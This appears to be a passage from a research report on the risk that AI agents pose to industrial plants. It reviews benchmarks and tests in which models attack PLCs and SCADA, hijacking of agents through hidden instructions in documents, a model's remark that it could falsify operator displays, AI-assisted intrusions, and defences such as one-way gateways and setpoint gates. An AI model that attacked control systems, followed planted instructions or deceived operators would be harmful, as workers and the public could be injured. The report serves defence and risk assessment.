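PLCBench included no separate safety instrumented system and no human operators. Its protection consisted of rules in the PLC's own program, which the agents weren't allowed to change. These rules acted only at extremes, so the process could enter a harmful state before they took effect. In the single-tank process, the harmful state began at 85 per cent, but the program didn't shut the inlet and open the drain until 90 per cent. Of the 34 runs with a relevant write, 25 reached the goal. In the temperature process, the harmful state began at 130 °C and the program cut the heating at 135 °C. Of the 36 runs with a relevant write, 20 reached the goal.

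Rules that check one variable at a time also missed harmful combinations. When the level in the heated tank rose too far, the program closed the inlet and opened the drain but did not adjust the heater. Agents reached the combined goal of high level and high temperature in 19 of 34 runs. The four linked tanks were harder because raising the level in one affected the others. Agents succeeded there in only 11 of 33 runs, and in 14 they never kept the process outside its warning limits for five seconds.

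The bottle-washing plant has a similar gap between the scalding setpoint of 80 °C and the safety system's limit of 85 °C.

Agents did better when they could see more of the process. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs on the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, leaving out the single tank, and showed the agents additional measurements, the state of the control loops and short summaries of recent changes. The success rate after a relevant write rose from 44.2 per cent (38 of 86 runs) to 64.0 per cent (57 of 89). The extra information made no difference to finding or reading the PLC. It probably helped because agents could see how the process was responding and correct their next change. The size of the gain is uncertain. If the runs were independent, its 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 5 to 34 percentage points.

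PLCBench may overstate the danger to a real plant in some ways. The researchers deliberately left the PLCs open to writing. The simulator also delivered its sensor readings through PLC memory that an agent could write to, whereas the bottle-washing tank's sensors have their own wires. The simulated process was a single tank that could fill from 50 to 85 per cent in under eight seconds, but many real processes are far slower, which gives operators time to react. The test also understates the danger in one way, because its rules prohibited the agents from altering the PLC's program. An intruder on an engineering workstation could remove an interlock before disturbing the process.

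The researchers also defined the harmful states themselves. A tank that is 87 per cent full hasn't overflowed, and the study didn't assess damage to equipment. The 31.3 per cent is therefore the share of runs that held a process in an abnormal state, and nobody knows how many of those runs would have ended in an accident.

### Attacks that began outside the control network

PLCBench gave its agents a connection to the PLC at the start. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, tested the longer route from a network's perimeter to moving machinery. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, Booz Allen's isolated laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with hundreds of office and plant devices, real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm.

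In results published on 6 October 2026, Booz Allen reported that its models had achieved all eight objectives the firm set. One model got through the perimeter, reached the control zone and started acting there in little more than 16 minutes. In a separate test, a model found a robotic arm, gained administrator rights and moved it. Infocom, a Greek technology news site, reports that the models had the boundaries of the network's segments and some general directions, but no source code or engineering documents. They relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A skilled engineer could also have used these, but the models were much faster at work that would have taken several specialists days.

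The SCADA test is the most relevant to plants that run their own agents. A model found one gateway that already had authenticated sessions with 14 plant devices, including every PLC the model had identified. Anyone in control of that gateway could command all 14 devices without logging in to them. The model also took over an operator display and noted that it could make the screens show false readings while it changed the process. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that this was only an inference, and that the test didn't show the model deceiving a real operator.

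Firewalls, segmentation and security software on the computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller rejected a stop command at first, and in one run a local control setting prevented a remote motor start. The models often found another method or route. They also became harder to detect once they used the plant's trusted industrial protocols and connections.

A person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect. This limits what the tests show about an agent working alone, since a reviewer may have prevented mistakes that would have broken equipment or revealed the intrusion. Neither Help Net Security nor Infocom states whether the 16 minutes include time spent waiting for approval.

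Booz Allen also stands to gain from alarming results. A month earlier, Booz Allen (2026) announced a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers, and ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* describes its partnership with OpenAI, a leading model developer. The firm chose the objectives itself and hasn't named the two models it used, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or judge how hard it was to score eight out of eight. It does call the results preliminary. Accepting the gateway finding requires less trust in the firm than accepting the others, because SCADA software normally keeps connections open to many controllers.

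The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has obtained less dramatic results from a simulated attack called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack that ends in an industrial control system. The agent starts with access to the network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview got stuck in the office IT section and failed to complete the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't complete it either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

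Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Still, GPT-5.5 completed none of its attempts at Cooling Tower, although it succeeded in 79.2 per cent of its runs in PLCBench, where it began with a connection to the controller. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but their results fit the idea that reaching a controller can be harder than misusing it.

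These results may already be out of date, as newer models have come out since. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94 per cent. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its tests covered general computing, so they don't show whether Astra would also do better against a PLC.

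Planning an attack is easier for models than carrying one out. The security company Frenos asked ten models to find weaknesses in water and power systems and write attack plans, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The three best produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts. But the models worked from information that Frenos supplied, and some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have. Frenos, too, has a commercial interest in the threat, and a plan that looks workable on paper hasn't been tested against interlocks or operators.

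### A controller disabled by accident

Researchers at Forescout, which sells security monitoring for industrial networks, used Anthropic's Claude to help adapt an exploit they already had for one WAGO PLC to a similar WAGO model. Such an exploit uses a software flaw to run an attacker's own code on the controller, which can give more control than sending it ordinary commands.

The attempt succeeded, but only with extensive expert help. The researchers steered Claude away from dead ends, corrected false leads, supplied technical details and switched to a more capable model partway through. The final stage took eight and a half hours of session time over several days and cost $535.74 in model use. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. This admission makes the account more credible, because Forescout sells defences and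 has little to gain from it. The company's prediction that such attacks will soon need less expertise warrants more caution, because it gives customers a reason to buy the monitoring that Forescout sells.

The researchers then asked Claude to extend the exploit so that an attacker could control the PLC remotely. One of the programs Claude tried for this task wrote to the PLC's permanent storage and disabled the device for good. Nobody had intended to destroy the controller.

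Forescout concludes that an authorised agent taking a wrong action is a more immediate risk than an agent deciding on its own to attack a controller. One broken PLC is weak evidence for a general claim, and plants are unlikely to ask an agent to write experimental code for a controller's memory. But a plant might ask an agent to install new firmware (the software built into a device), and a mistake during installation could cause equally permanent damage.

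### What a hijacked agent would start with

An agent deployed on the engineering workstation would already have a connection to the PLC and the list of registers, so it wouldn't face the difficulty that ended 98 of the PLCBench runs. The success rate after a relevant write is therefore a better comparison for its chance of doing harm. That rate was 55 per cent for all models and 95 per cent for GPT 5.5. If the agent can also query the historian and SCADA, it has the kind of detailed view that was associated with more success in PLCBench.

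An agent with broad permissions may also have more ways to act. If it were installed on a SCADA gateway like the one in Booz Allen's laboratory, it would start with sessions to all 14 devices. With the engineering software, it could change the PLC's program, which PLCBench's rules didn't allow.

On the other hand, an outsider would first have to hijack the agent. The researchers in these tests gave the agents their harmful goals directly, whereas an instruction hidden in an email would have to override the engineer's request and the model's training. The hijack may also have to last for many actions. GPT 5.5 needed a median of 38 in its successful runs, partly to explore the PLC and partly to adjust its changes as the process responded. An engineer who had asked for a summary of a quotation might notice the agent doing so much. But an agent that already knows the registers could carry out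 a simple attack in far fewer actions, since raising the tank's setpoint to 80 °C takes one write.

The overall chance of harm is the product of three probabilities: that an attacker hijacks the agent, that the hijacked agent makes a relevant write, and that the write leads to a sustained harmful state. GPT-5.5 has results for the first and third. In Anthropic's benchmark, attackers hijacked it within 15 attempts in 20.8 per cent of cases, and in PLCBench, 95 per cent of its relevant writes led to sustained harm. The overall chance would therefore be about 20 per cent if a hijacked agent always made a relevant write, and about 10 per cent if it did so half the time. Attackers hijacked Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases, so its overall chance can't exceed 2 per cent even if every write does harm.

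These figures are not forecasts for a plant, because the hijacking results didn't come from control systems, PLCBench had no separate safety system, and nobody has published a measurement of the middle probability. The calculation does show that the choice of model could change the risk at least as much as whether the process is easy or hard to disturb.

### From a bad batch to an injury

The mildest likely consequence is defective product. If an agent lowers the bottle-washing tank's setpoint to 50 °C, the temperature stays far from any safety limit, and the line may produce poorly washed bottles until somebody tests one. At 6,000 bottles an hour, an eight-hour shift could produce 48,000 of them. The loss grows if the agent could also have altered the temperature records, because the plant then can't tell which batches are good. Eurasia Review argues that customers may refuse goods with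 untrustworthy production records even when the machines are unharmed.

A larger change may trip the safety system. With a setpoint of 95 °C, the water would heat from 60 to 85 °C in about 58 minutes, and the safety system would cut the heater's power. Nobody would be hurt, but the line would stop while staff looked for the cause. If the wrong setpoint were still in the PLC when they restarted, the same thing would happen again an hour later, and they might begin to suspect that the safety thermometer is faulty.

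A stoppage lasts longer if the controller no longer works. After an accident like Forescout's, the plant would need a replacement PLC and a trusted copy of the control program. Intruders have caused long stoppages without any known help from AI. Help Net Security mentions a British gas-turbine plant that was offline for four days.

Damage to equipment usually requires a protective rule to be missing as well. An agent that can only write setpoints can't bypass the tank's level interlock, but one that can change the PLC's program could delete the interlock. The heater would be safe until the water fell low enough to expose it, so the damage might come days after the change, when nobody connects the two.

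An injury can occur without any of the earlier consequences. At 80 °C, the washing line keeps running, the safety system does not activate and the equipment is undamaged, but a worker who clears a jammed bottle by hand may be scalded. A robotic arm making a normal movement can also hurt someone within its reach. In both cases, the harm depends on where people are, which a PLC often has no sensor to detect.

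The severity of the worst case depends mostly on the process. Hot water can injure people beside the tank, while a chemical reactor may contain enough heat, pressure or poison to harm people outside the plant. Even modest equipment can be dangerous if its temperature control fails. In France, hackers spoiled food and started fires by manipulating supermarket refrigerators, according to Yeni Şafak.

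## How widely are agents connected to plant equipment, and what incidents are known?

About one in ten industrial organisations may have AI that can send commands to its control systems, but that estimate comes from a single survey, which covers much more than agents. Attackers have used AI to look for a way into a Mexican water utility's controls and to write tools for Siemens PLCs, but neither case is known to have disturbed a physical process. The attacks that disturbed physical processes in 2026, at American water utilities and a small British power plant, have no publicly known link to AI.

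### What the surveys counted

The SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, surveyed industrial organisations in 2026 about AI in their plants. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), 37 per cent had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the operational deployments, 26 per cent could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26 per cent of respondents didn't know whether theirs could.

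If SANS counted pilots as operational deployments, 26 per cent of 37 per cent is 9.6 per cent of all the organisations surveyed. Adding those that didn't know gives an upper limit of about 19 per cent. Both figures are lower if SANS left pilots out.

Neither Help Net Security nor SANS's announcement gives the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, so outsiders can't work out the margin of error. With 300 respondents, 37 per cent would be 111 organisations, and the true share of such organisations with write access could be anywhere from 18 to 34 per cent because of sampling error alone. With 100 respondents, the range would be 12 to 40 per cent. People who answer a survey about AI in plants may also be more interested in AI than most, which would inflate the adoption figure.

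SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) acknowledges a sponsor and announces a presentation of the results on 6 October. The sponsor was most likely OPSWAT, a security company whose director of product marketing was due to present the results with the survey report's author, Michael Hoffman. A security company gains more from alarming figures about attacks than from high adoption figures, so the sponsorship is a stronger reason to doubt the attack figures than the adoption figures.

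The bigger problem is that the SANS figures estimate how many organisations let some kind of AI change the process, and that AI need not be an agent. A model that forecasts how fast the bottle-washing tank will cool, and adjusts the setpoint slightly every hour, would be AI for process control with write access. It doesn't read email or choose among tools, so it isn't an agent, and instructions hidden in a supplier's quotation can't hijack it.

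Other surveys used different definitions and got very different results. The network equipment maker Cisco surveyed more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026). Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports results from a Takepoint Research survey. Nozomi and another security vendor sponsored that survey, which covered only AI used for plant cybersecurity. *Honeywell*, from the Azerbaijani news agency Trend, gives figures for the same use from the automation company Honeywell.

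| Survey in 2026 | What the figure counts | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco | Industrial AI deployed at scale | 61% |
| SANS | AI for automation, optimisation or process control, deployed or in pilot | 37% |
| Honeywell | "Autonomous or agentic" AI that detects threats | 23% |
| Takepoint | Agentic AI for cybersecurity, in a pilot or proof of concept | 16.2% |
| Takepoint | Agentic AI for cybersecurity, in production | 5.0% |

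Cisco's figure is probably the highest because it includes uses such as quality inspection, where a camera checks bottles for cracks but doesn't change setpoints. Honeywell's and Takepoint's figures may differ because of the word "autonomous", which could describe an ordinary detector that raises alarms without a person's help.

Only the Honeywell and Takepoint figures cover agents specifically, and those agents monitor networks. Much of that work requires only read access, so the figures are weak evidence of how many agents can send commands to machines. The SANS figures cover AI with write access in general, so agents with write access should be rarer than those figures suggest, not counting any that respondents didn't know about.

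### Why a plant may not know what its AI can do

A quarter of respondents couldn't say whether their AI can send commands. According to Help Net Security's summary of the SANS report, this is because such a system usually involves an AI platform, a cloud host and the automation vendor whose equipment it reaches, and no single party documents what the combination can do.

Suppose the bottle-washing plant subscribes to an energy-saving service. According to the AI company's manual, the company's software calculates the best tank temperature every hour and publishes the result to the cloud. The cloud host's documents explain how it delivers messages to any program that subscribes to them. The PLC's manufacturer supplied a gateway between the cloud and the SCADA server, and the gateway's manual says it can read or write tags, depending on the account it uses. During installation, a technician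 gave the gateway an account with full rights because the first account he tried produced an error. All three documents are accurate, but none mentions that a number calculated by the AI company can become the tank's setpoint.

An agent's role can also change after someone has checked it. If a manager ticks "apply recommendations automatically" on the AI company's website, an agent that only gave advice starts controlling equipment, even though nobody has changed anything at the plant itself.

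Divisions between teams within the company make this harder to notice. Help Net Security reports that 43 per cent of organisations in Cisco's survey had little or no cooperation between IT and OT teams. If IT staff manage the cloud contract and control engineers manage the gateway, each group may assume that the other has checked. Nozomi Networks reports that only 11.9 per cent of Takepoint's respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation.

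Some of the "don't know" answers may only mean that a security manager filled in the questionnaire when a control engineer at the same site knew the answer. Even so, a security manager who doesn't know that a command path exists is unlikely to be monitoring it.

The path is a risk even when the AI works correctly. An intruder who takes over the AI company's account with the cloud host could publish 80 °C as the recommended temperature, and the gateway would pass it on. The SANS report warns that a compromised path could push a setpoint beyond the equipment's safe limits, or change it faster than the process can handle, causing an unplanned shutdown or a safety trip.

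### Agents that nobody approved

Surveys ask organisations what they have deployed, so they are likely to miss agents that engineers install on their own initiative. The evidence for such agents in plants is thin. The trade magazine article *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, from Food Engineering, describes well-meaning employees who experiment with ChatGPT and similar services to improve the performance and maintenance of control systems. In SANS Institute's account of talks by industry specialists, Teri Green of Elevate Energy warns about "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees, contractors and suppliers use without permission, which she considers often a greater risk than the AI program an organisation deploys.

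Neither source gives a number, and both focus mainly on people handing plant data to outside services. An engineer who pastes the tank's control program into a chatbot has leaked it, but the chatbot can't reach the PLC. To avoid copying and pasting, she might install an agent on the engineering workstation, where it could reach the PLC through her account. No one knows how many engineers have done this, and internet scans for OpenClaw would miss a workstation behind a firewall.

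### A water utility in Monterrey

The most detailed account of an attacker using AI to look for plant equipment comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity firm, recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to help with the part about the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

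The intruder got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Anthropic's Claude explore it, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude found a server running vNode, an industrial gateway that connects plant equipment to office systems and has a web page for monitoring and control. Although the intruder had shown no earlier interest in control systems and little knowledge of them, Claude identified the page as a possible route to the utility's equipment and rated it a valuable target.

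A single password protected the page. Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation, made lists that combined default passwords with guesses based on the victim, and tried them in a large automated attack. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had breached the control systems.

AI mainly saved the intruder time. Claude wrote the main attack program, which had 17,000 lines and 49 modules built on publicly known techniques, and kept revising it as parts failed. It also turned a basic program for controlling hijacked computers into a professional one within two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of such work to hours. Dragos found no new method of attacking industrial equipment and writes that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure.

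That last judgement is more credible because Dragos sells industrial security and could profit from a more alarming conclusion. Its advice that prevention alone will become less effective calls for more caution, because it favours the monitoring that Dragos sells. In this case, a password that Claude couldn't guess seems to have been enough to keep it out. If the utility had installed its own agent on the vNode server, with an account for the gateway, anyone who hijacked that agent would have had access to the gateway without needing to guess the password.

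### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies warned of attackers who were connecting directly to industrial controllers. According to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers use internet scanning services to find Siemens S7 controllers that are reachable from outside and run outdated software or have default passwords. They then connect with AI-generated Python scripts that look like ordinary monitoring tools and use snap7, a public software library for the controllers' own protocol. The scripts can read and change a PLC's memory, configuration and program.

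The targets include every S7-1500 model, among them the F-series, which Siemens makes for safety functions. The most targeted sectors are manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

The agencies say the attackers have read and written blocks of data in PLCs. They think the attackers are learning how plants work and testing tools so that they can cause disruption later. The agencies report no process that the attackers have disrupted. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, a university centre, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing.

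The advisory doesn't name a group, give the number of affected plants or explain how the agencies recognised the scripts as AI-generated. It also describes a smaller role for AI than in the laboratory tests on PLCs, where an agent chose each step itself. Here, people may have picked the targets and run the scripts. The agencies' claim that AI dramatically reduces the skill and time needed to write such scripts is plausible, but the library and the information about the controllers' flaws were already public.

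Some owners may not know they are exposed. The agencies address their warning particularly to plants whose suppliers or system integrators have remote access to a PLC, because the supplier may own the connection that makes the controller reachable.

The agencies also advise plants to watch for Python programs that use snap7 on engineering workstations. A deployed agent with command-line access might write such a program if an engineer asked it for the tank's temperature. Security staff would then have to find out whether the script came from an intruder, an agent working normally or an agent that an intruder had hijacked.

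This difficulty also affects the SANS survey's figures on attacks. According to Help Net Security, 58 per cent of respondents had seen adaptive malware designed to evade detection in plants, and 39 per cent had seen automated scanning and exploitation of exposed devices. Only 18 per cent were very confident that their security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, and another 55 per cent were somewhat confident. Investigators can rarely tell from network traffic whether a person or a model wrote the program that sent it, so some of what respondents saw may have been ordinary malware. Dragos could describe Claude's part in Monterrey in such detail because it had the attacker's scripts.

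### Attacks that disrupted equipment

Help Net Security reported in October 2026 that other attacks had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over the previous six months, causing flooding and loss of water pressure. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that one coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water utilities around the time of the British power plant incident in July.

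Officials have confirmed only part of what newspapers reported about the British incident. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but didn't name it. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) quotes his department as saying that the wider energy system was never at risk. The four-day shutdown and the link to Iran come from a report in the Telegraph. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) notes that other newspapers largely repeated that report and that official bodies have released almost no information. Robert M. Lee, who heads Dragos, thinks Iran was probably responsible but warns that another country could have staged the attack to look Iranian. Of these accounts, only Help Net Security's October article describes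 the site as a gas-turbine plant.

According to the same article, nobody has publicly attributed the water attacks or the British stoppage to AI. The attackers may still have used it, for instance to write scripts. The British authorities haven't explained how the intruders got in, so outsiders can't tell whether AI or any software agent at the plant was involved.

A stoppage may last for days partly because few plants can run for long without their control systems. In SANS's main industrial security survey, which is separate from the one on AI, only 15 per cent of 696 practitioners said their critical processes could keep producing safely by hand for more than 48 hours. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that another 40 per cent didn't know. A plant that lost its controls because of an agent's mistake would face the same problem.

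### Has a plant's own agent stopped production?

The surveys, advisories and incident reports described here, which run to December 2026, include no case of a deployed agent causing a plant to lose production. Such a case may still be recorded in a local newspaper, a court document or a company's accounts.

*Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, comes closest to claiming large-scale harm from deployed agents. It states that OpenClaw has caused data leaks, fraud and system takeovers by attackers, but classes the matter as a hazard because no specific harm has been reported. It doesn't mention any plant. Food Engineering cites an IBM study in which 13 per cent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, but these occurred in company systems outside the plant. The accident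 with Replit's coding agent didn't involve a plant either.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that agents in plants are safe, partly because most stoppages probably never become public. In SANS's main survey, 34 per cent of respondents reported a security incident in their industrial systems within a year, and 72 per cent of the incidents caused downtime. If each affected respondent had one incident, the 696 respondents had about 170 stoppages. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, a security vendor, counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and SANS's "downtime" includes systems that stopped while the plant kept running. Several respondents may also have worked for the same company, but the gap is still large enough to suggest that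 public counts miss many stoppages.

The British case became public about a month after it happened, and only because a newspaper found out. A company has even less reason to announce that its own agent spoiled a batch, since it has no attacker to blame and may have to explain why it gave the agent write access.

The staff may not know that the agent was responsible. The log may show the name of the engineer whose account it used, so investigators may blame human error. Many plants also can't see much of what happens on their networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that only 13 per cent of respondents claimed full visibility of an attack's stages across their office and plant systems. An agent's mistake would be even harder to recognise if it set off no alarm, like the wrong air pressure that left some bottles wet.

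The number of agents also affects how likely the public is to hear of an incident. If 200 plants worldwide let an agent change settings, and each had a 2 per cent chance per year of a stoppage caused by the agent, there would be four such stoppages a year on average. If one in 20 of these became public with the cause correctly identified, each plant would have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a public case. The chance of no public cases in a year would then be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent.

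With 20,000 such plants and the same rates, there would be about 400 stoppages a year and some 20 public cases, so a complete lack of reports would be very surprising. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the lack of reports can rule out. Agents are unlikely to be both common in control rooms and a frequent cause of stoppages, unless companies hide or misread nearly all of those stoppages. But agents could easily be failing often without any public reports if few plants have yet allowed them to change anything.

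## Which technical barriers limit what an agent can do to a plant?

The most dependable barriers are those an agent cannot change, such as a missing network route, a read-only account or a range check on another computer. Rules written into the agent's instructions are weaker. In one test on a simulated motor controller, they let through 15 of 200 dangerous commands, while checks in ordinary program code let through none. Even good checks can miss a harmful combination of permitted commands, and barriers that run on the agent's own computer may fail together.

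### Zones and conduits

ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. A plant that follows it groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls every connection, or conduit, between them. In practice, a conduit is usually a firewall or a one-way gateway (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026, *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0*). If a firewall blocks connections from the office to the control zone, someone who hijacks an agent on an office computer has no route to the tank's PLC.

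The firewall doesn't help if the agent is already inside the control zone. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) works through an example with an old PLC and a conduit for suppliers. One layer checks identities and controls who may enter the conduit. A protocol proxy then inspects each Modbus message on its way to the PLC and restricts which functions the session may use. It could let a supplier read registers but not write to them. However, the proxy doesn't inspect a session that starts inside the zone, such as one from an agent on the engineering workstation.

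Smaller zones can close much of this gap. In their test network, Sain and colleagues put old devices, including an imitation Modbus temperature controller, in a separate zone behind a firewall. A server in that zone passes the devices' data to the rest of the plant over a secured protocol. It responds in under 2.6 milliseconds, a negligible delay for a tank of water. The main drawbacks are the extra equipment and setup work. A plant could also isolate the old devices completely, but it would lose the process optimisation that needs their data.

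### Sending data out without letting commands in

CISA and its partner agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, and the AI system has no standing connection back into the plant. For example, the tank's SCADA server could copy its readings every minute to a database in the buffer zone, and an agent in the office could query the copy.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, uses hardware to let data flow from the plant to the office but not back. A typical one has a light source on the plant side and a light sensor on the office side, with nothing that could carry a signal the other way. An outsider who hijacks an agent on the office side can't change a setpoint through the gateway, whatever passwords the agent has.

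The gateway doesn't stop the agent from giving bad advice. If the agent wrongly tells an operator that the tank should be at 80 °C and the operator believes it, the operator can enter that value by hand. The gateway also doesn't keep the exported data secret. Its main drawback is that the agent can't do any job that requires writing to the control system, and it can't request a reading that nobody chose to export.

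A copy also protects the plant when an agent requests too much data. Hawkes (2026), in *AI Powered OT DevOps*, gives an illustrative example of an agent that is asked about one boiler's performance over a month. It finds 200 boilers, requests the history of all of them, hits a time limit and then requests them one by one. Hawkes, a product manager at the industrial software company AVEVA, warns that this could quickly overwhelm a historian that the plant needs for production. If the agent queried a copy in the buffer zone instead, it would slow down only that copy.

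An agent that has to write to the control system needs a connection to it. The agencies advise routing any new connection through the plant's existing buffer zone or jump host, a guarded computer that all incoming sessions must pass through. Operators can then monitor and cut the connection in one place, but a harmful command from an approved session can still pass through.

### A separate identity for the agent

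A plant can give the agent its own account, rather than an engineer's, with permission to read the tank's temperature and level and perhaps to write its setpoint. The log then shows which changes the agent made, a distinction that CISA and its partners ask for.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. If the agent's digital token expires after 15 minutes, a thief who copies it at night can't use it the next morning, whereas a saved password may work for years. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, describes tokens that carry specific rights, such as read-only access, and gateways that check permissions before each tool call. *SMCP* (2026) proposes a secured version of MCP in which both sides of a connection prove their identity and each action carries a record of who delegated it.

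Access tokens don't stop an attacker from tricking an agent into misusing its own permissions, which is known as the confused deputy problem. If a planted email persuades the agent to set the tank to 80 °C, the agent presents its own valid token and the write succeeds. Tokens also require a server or proxy in front of the tank's PLC to check them, because plain Modbus can't. Staff have to issue, renew and withdraw the tokens, and if the computer that issues them fails, the agent may stop halfway through a task.

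### Tools the agent doesn't have

An allow-list names the tools an agent may use, and the program around the model refuses every other call. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a strict version in which the model can only choose from a fixed set of actions, and a separate program allows or denies each one. The paper proves that no text from the model can cause a denied action if the program is correct and every action passes through it. An agent that also has a command line can bypass the program, so the second condition no longer holds. The proof also covers only authorisation, so if the rules permit a setpoint of 80 °C, the program will pass it on even if that temperature is unsafe.

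The plant should also make the MCP server's SCADA account read-only, because removing the write tool may not be enough. If the server offers only a tool for reading the tank's temperature but logs in to SCADA with an account that can write, an update to the server could add a write tool that would work immediately. In the WinCC demonstration, in which a hidden sentence in a PDF switched on a mock pump, a read-only SCADA account would probably have blocked the command even with the write tool installed and the confirmation switched off.

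This barrier costs little to set up, but the plant loses the labour savings from the agent because an engineer has to read its suggestion and type in the new value.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

A plant that does give an agent write access can state the agent's limits in the prompt or enforce them in a program that the model can't alter. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *APEXA* at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. Their agent analyses data from a powerful X-ray source and can also move the motors that position equipment.

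Researchers wrote 50 dangerous requests and gave each one to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The requests included moving a motor beyond its range, moving it more than half its travel at once, and ignoring all limits. When the safety rules were only in the prompt, the models issued 15 dangerous commands in 200 trials, and every model issued at least one. Nine of the 15 were very large single moves and four were out of range. When the rules were in code, with five checks run before any command reached the simulated controller, there were none.

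The score of zero follows from the design, since a program that rejects positions beyond a limit does so whichever model sends them. A plant also needs to know how many useful commands its gate blocks, which this test did not measure. Refusal was the right answer to all 50 requests, so a gate that refused everything would have scored just as well.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) reports larger gaps with Mistral 7B, a small model that turned operators' requests into proposed controller changes. The study ran the model with and without an instruction to refuse unsafe requests.

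| Type of request | Number of requests | Actions proposed without the instruction | Actions proposed with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value outside the permitted range | 35 | 30 | 7 |
| Bypass a protection | 87 | 83 | 66 |
| Unsupported claim of approval | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The instruction worked best for ranges, probably because the model had the permitted ranges and only needed to compare two numbers. Larger models would probably do better, but the trials at Argonne suggest they would still make mistakes.

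### A setpoint gate for the tank

Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI in plants, recommends checking an AI system's setpoints against equipment specifications, as control systems already do with operators' input. According to Help Net Security, he would also add checks between the AI and the controller to reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, flag anything outside the normal operating range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes.

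A simple gate for the bottle-washing tank could apply the first two of these checks. It would run on its own small computer between the agent and the PLC, permit setpoints from 60 to 85 °C, and change the setpoint by at most 2 °C a minute.

| Current setpoint | Agent's request | What the gate does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 °C | 95 °C | Rejects it, because 95 is above 85 |
| 60 °C | 50 °C | Rejects it, because 50 is below 60 |
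| 70 °C | 84 °C | Raises the setpoint in steps for seven minutes (14 ÷ 2) |
| 60 °C | 80 °C | Raises the setpoint in steps for ten minutes |

The gate would stop a typing error, an invented value or a crude attack. It wouldn't stop the scalding temperature of 80 °C, because the plant sometimes cleans the empty washing line with water that hot, so the allowed range has to include it.

The cap on the rate of change also gives limited protection here. The heater warms the water by only about 0.43 °C a minute, so the rise from 70 to 84 °C takes about 33 minutes with or without the gate. The cap would have to be below 0.43 °C a minute to slow the water's rise much. It does give an operator up to seven minutes to cancel the change before the setpoint reaches its final value. A cap would help far more in a faster process, such as a compressor that can change pressure in seconds.

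The upper limit is also too high. The PLC's program switches the heater off one degree above the setpoint, so at a setpoint of 84 °C the heater stays on until the water reaches 85 °C, when the safety system cuts the power and stops the line. The gate should cap the setpoint lower, for example at 82 °C, to leave a margin below the safety limit.

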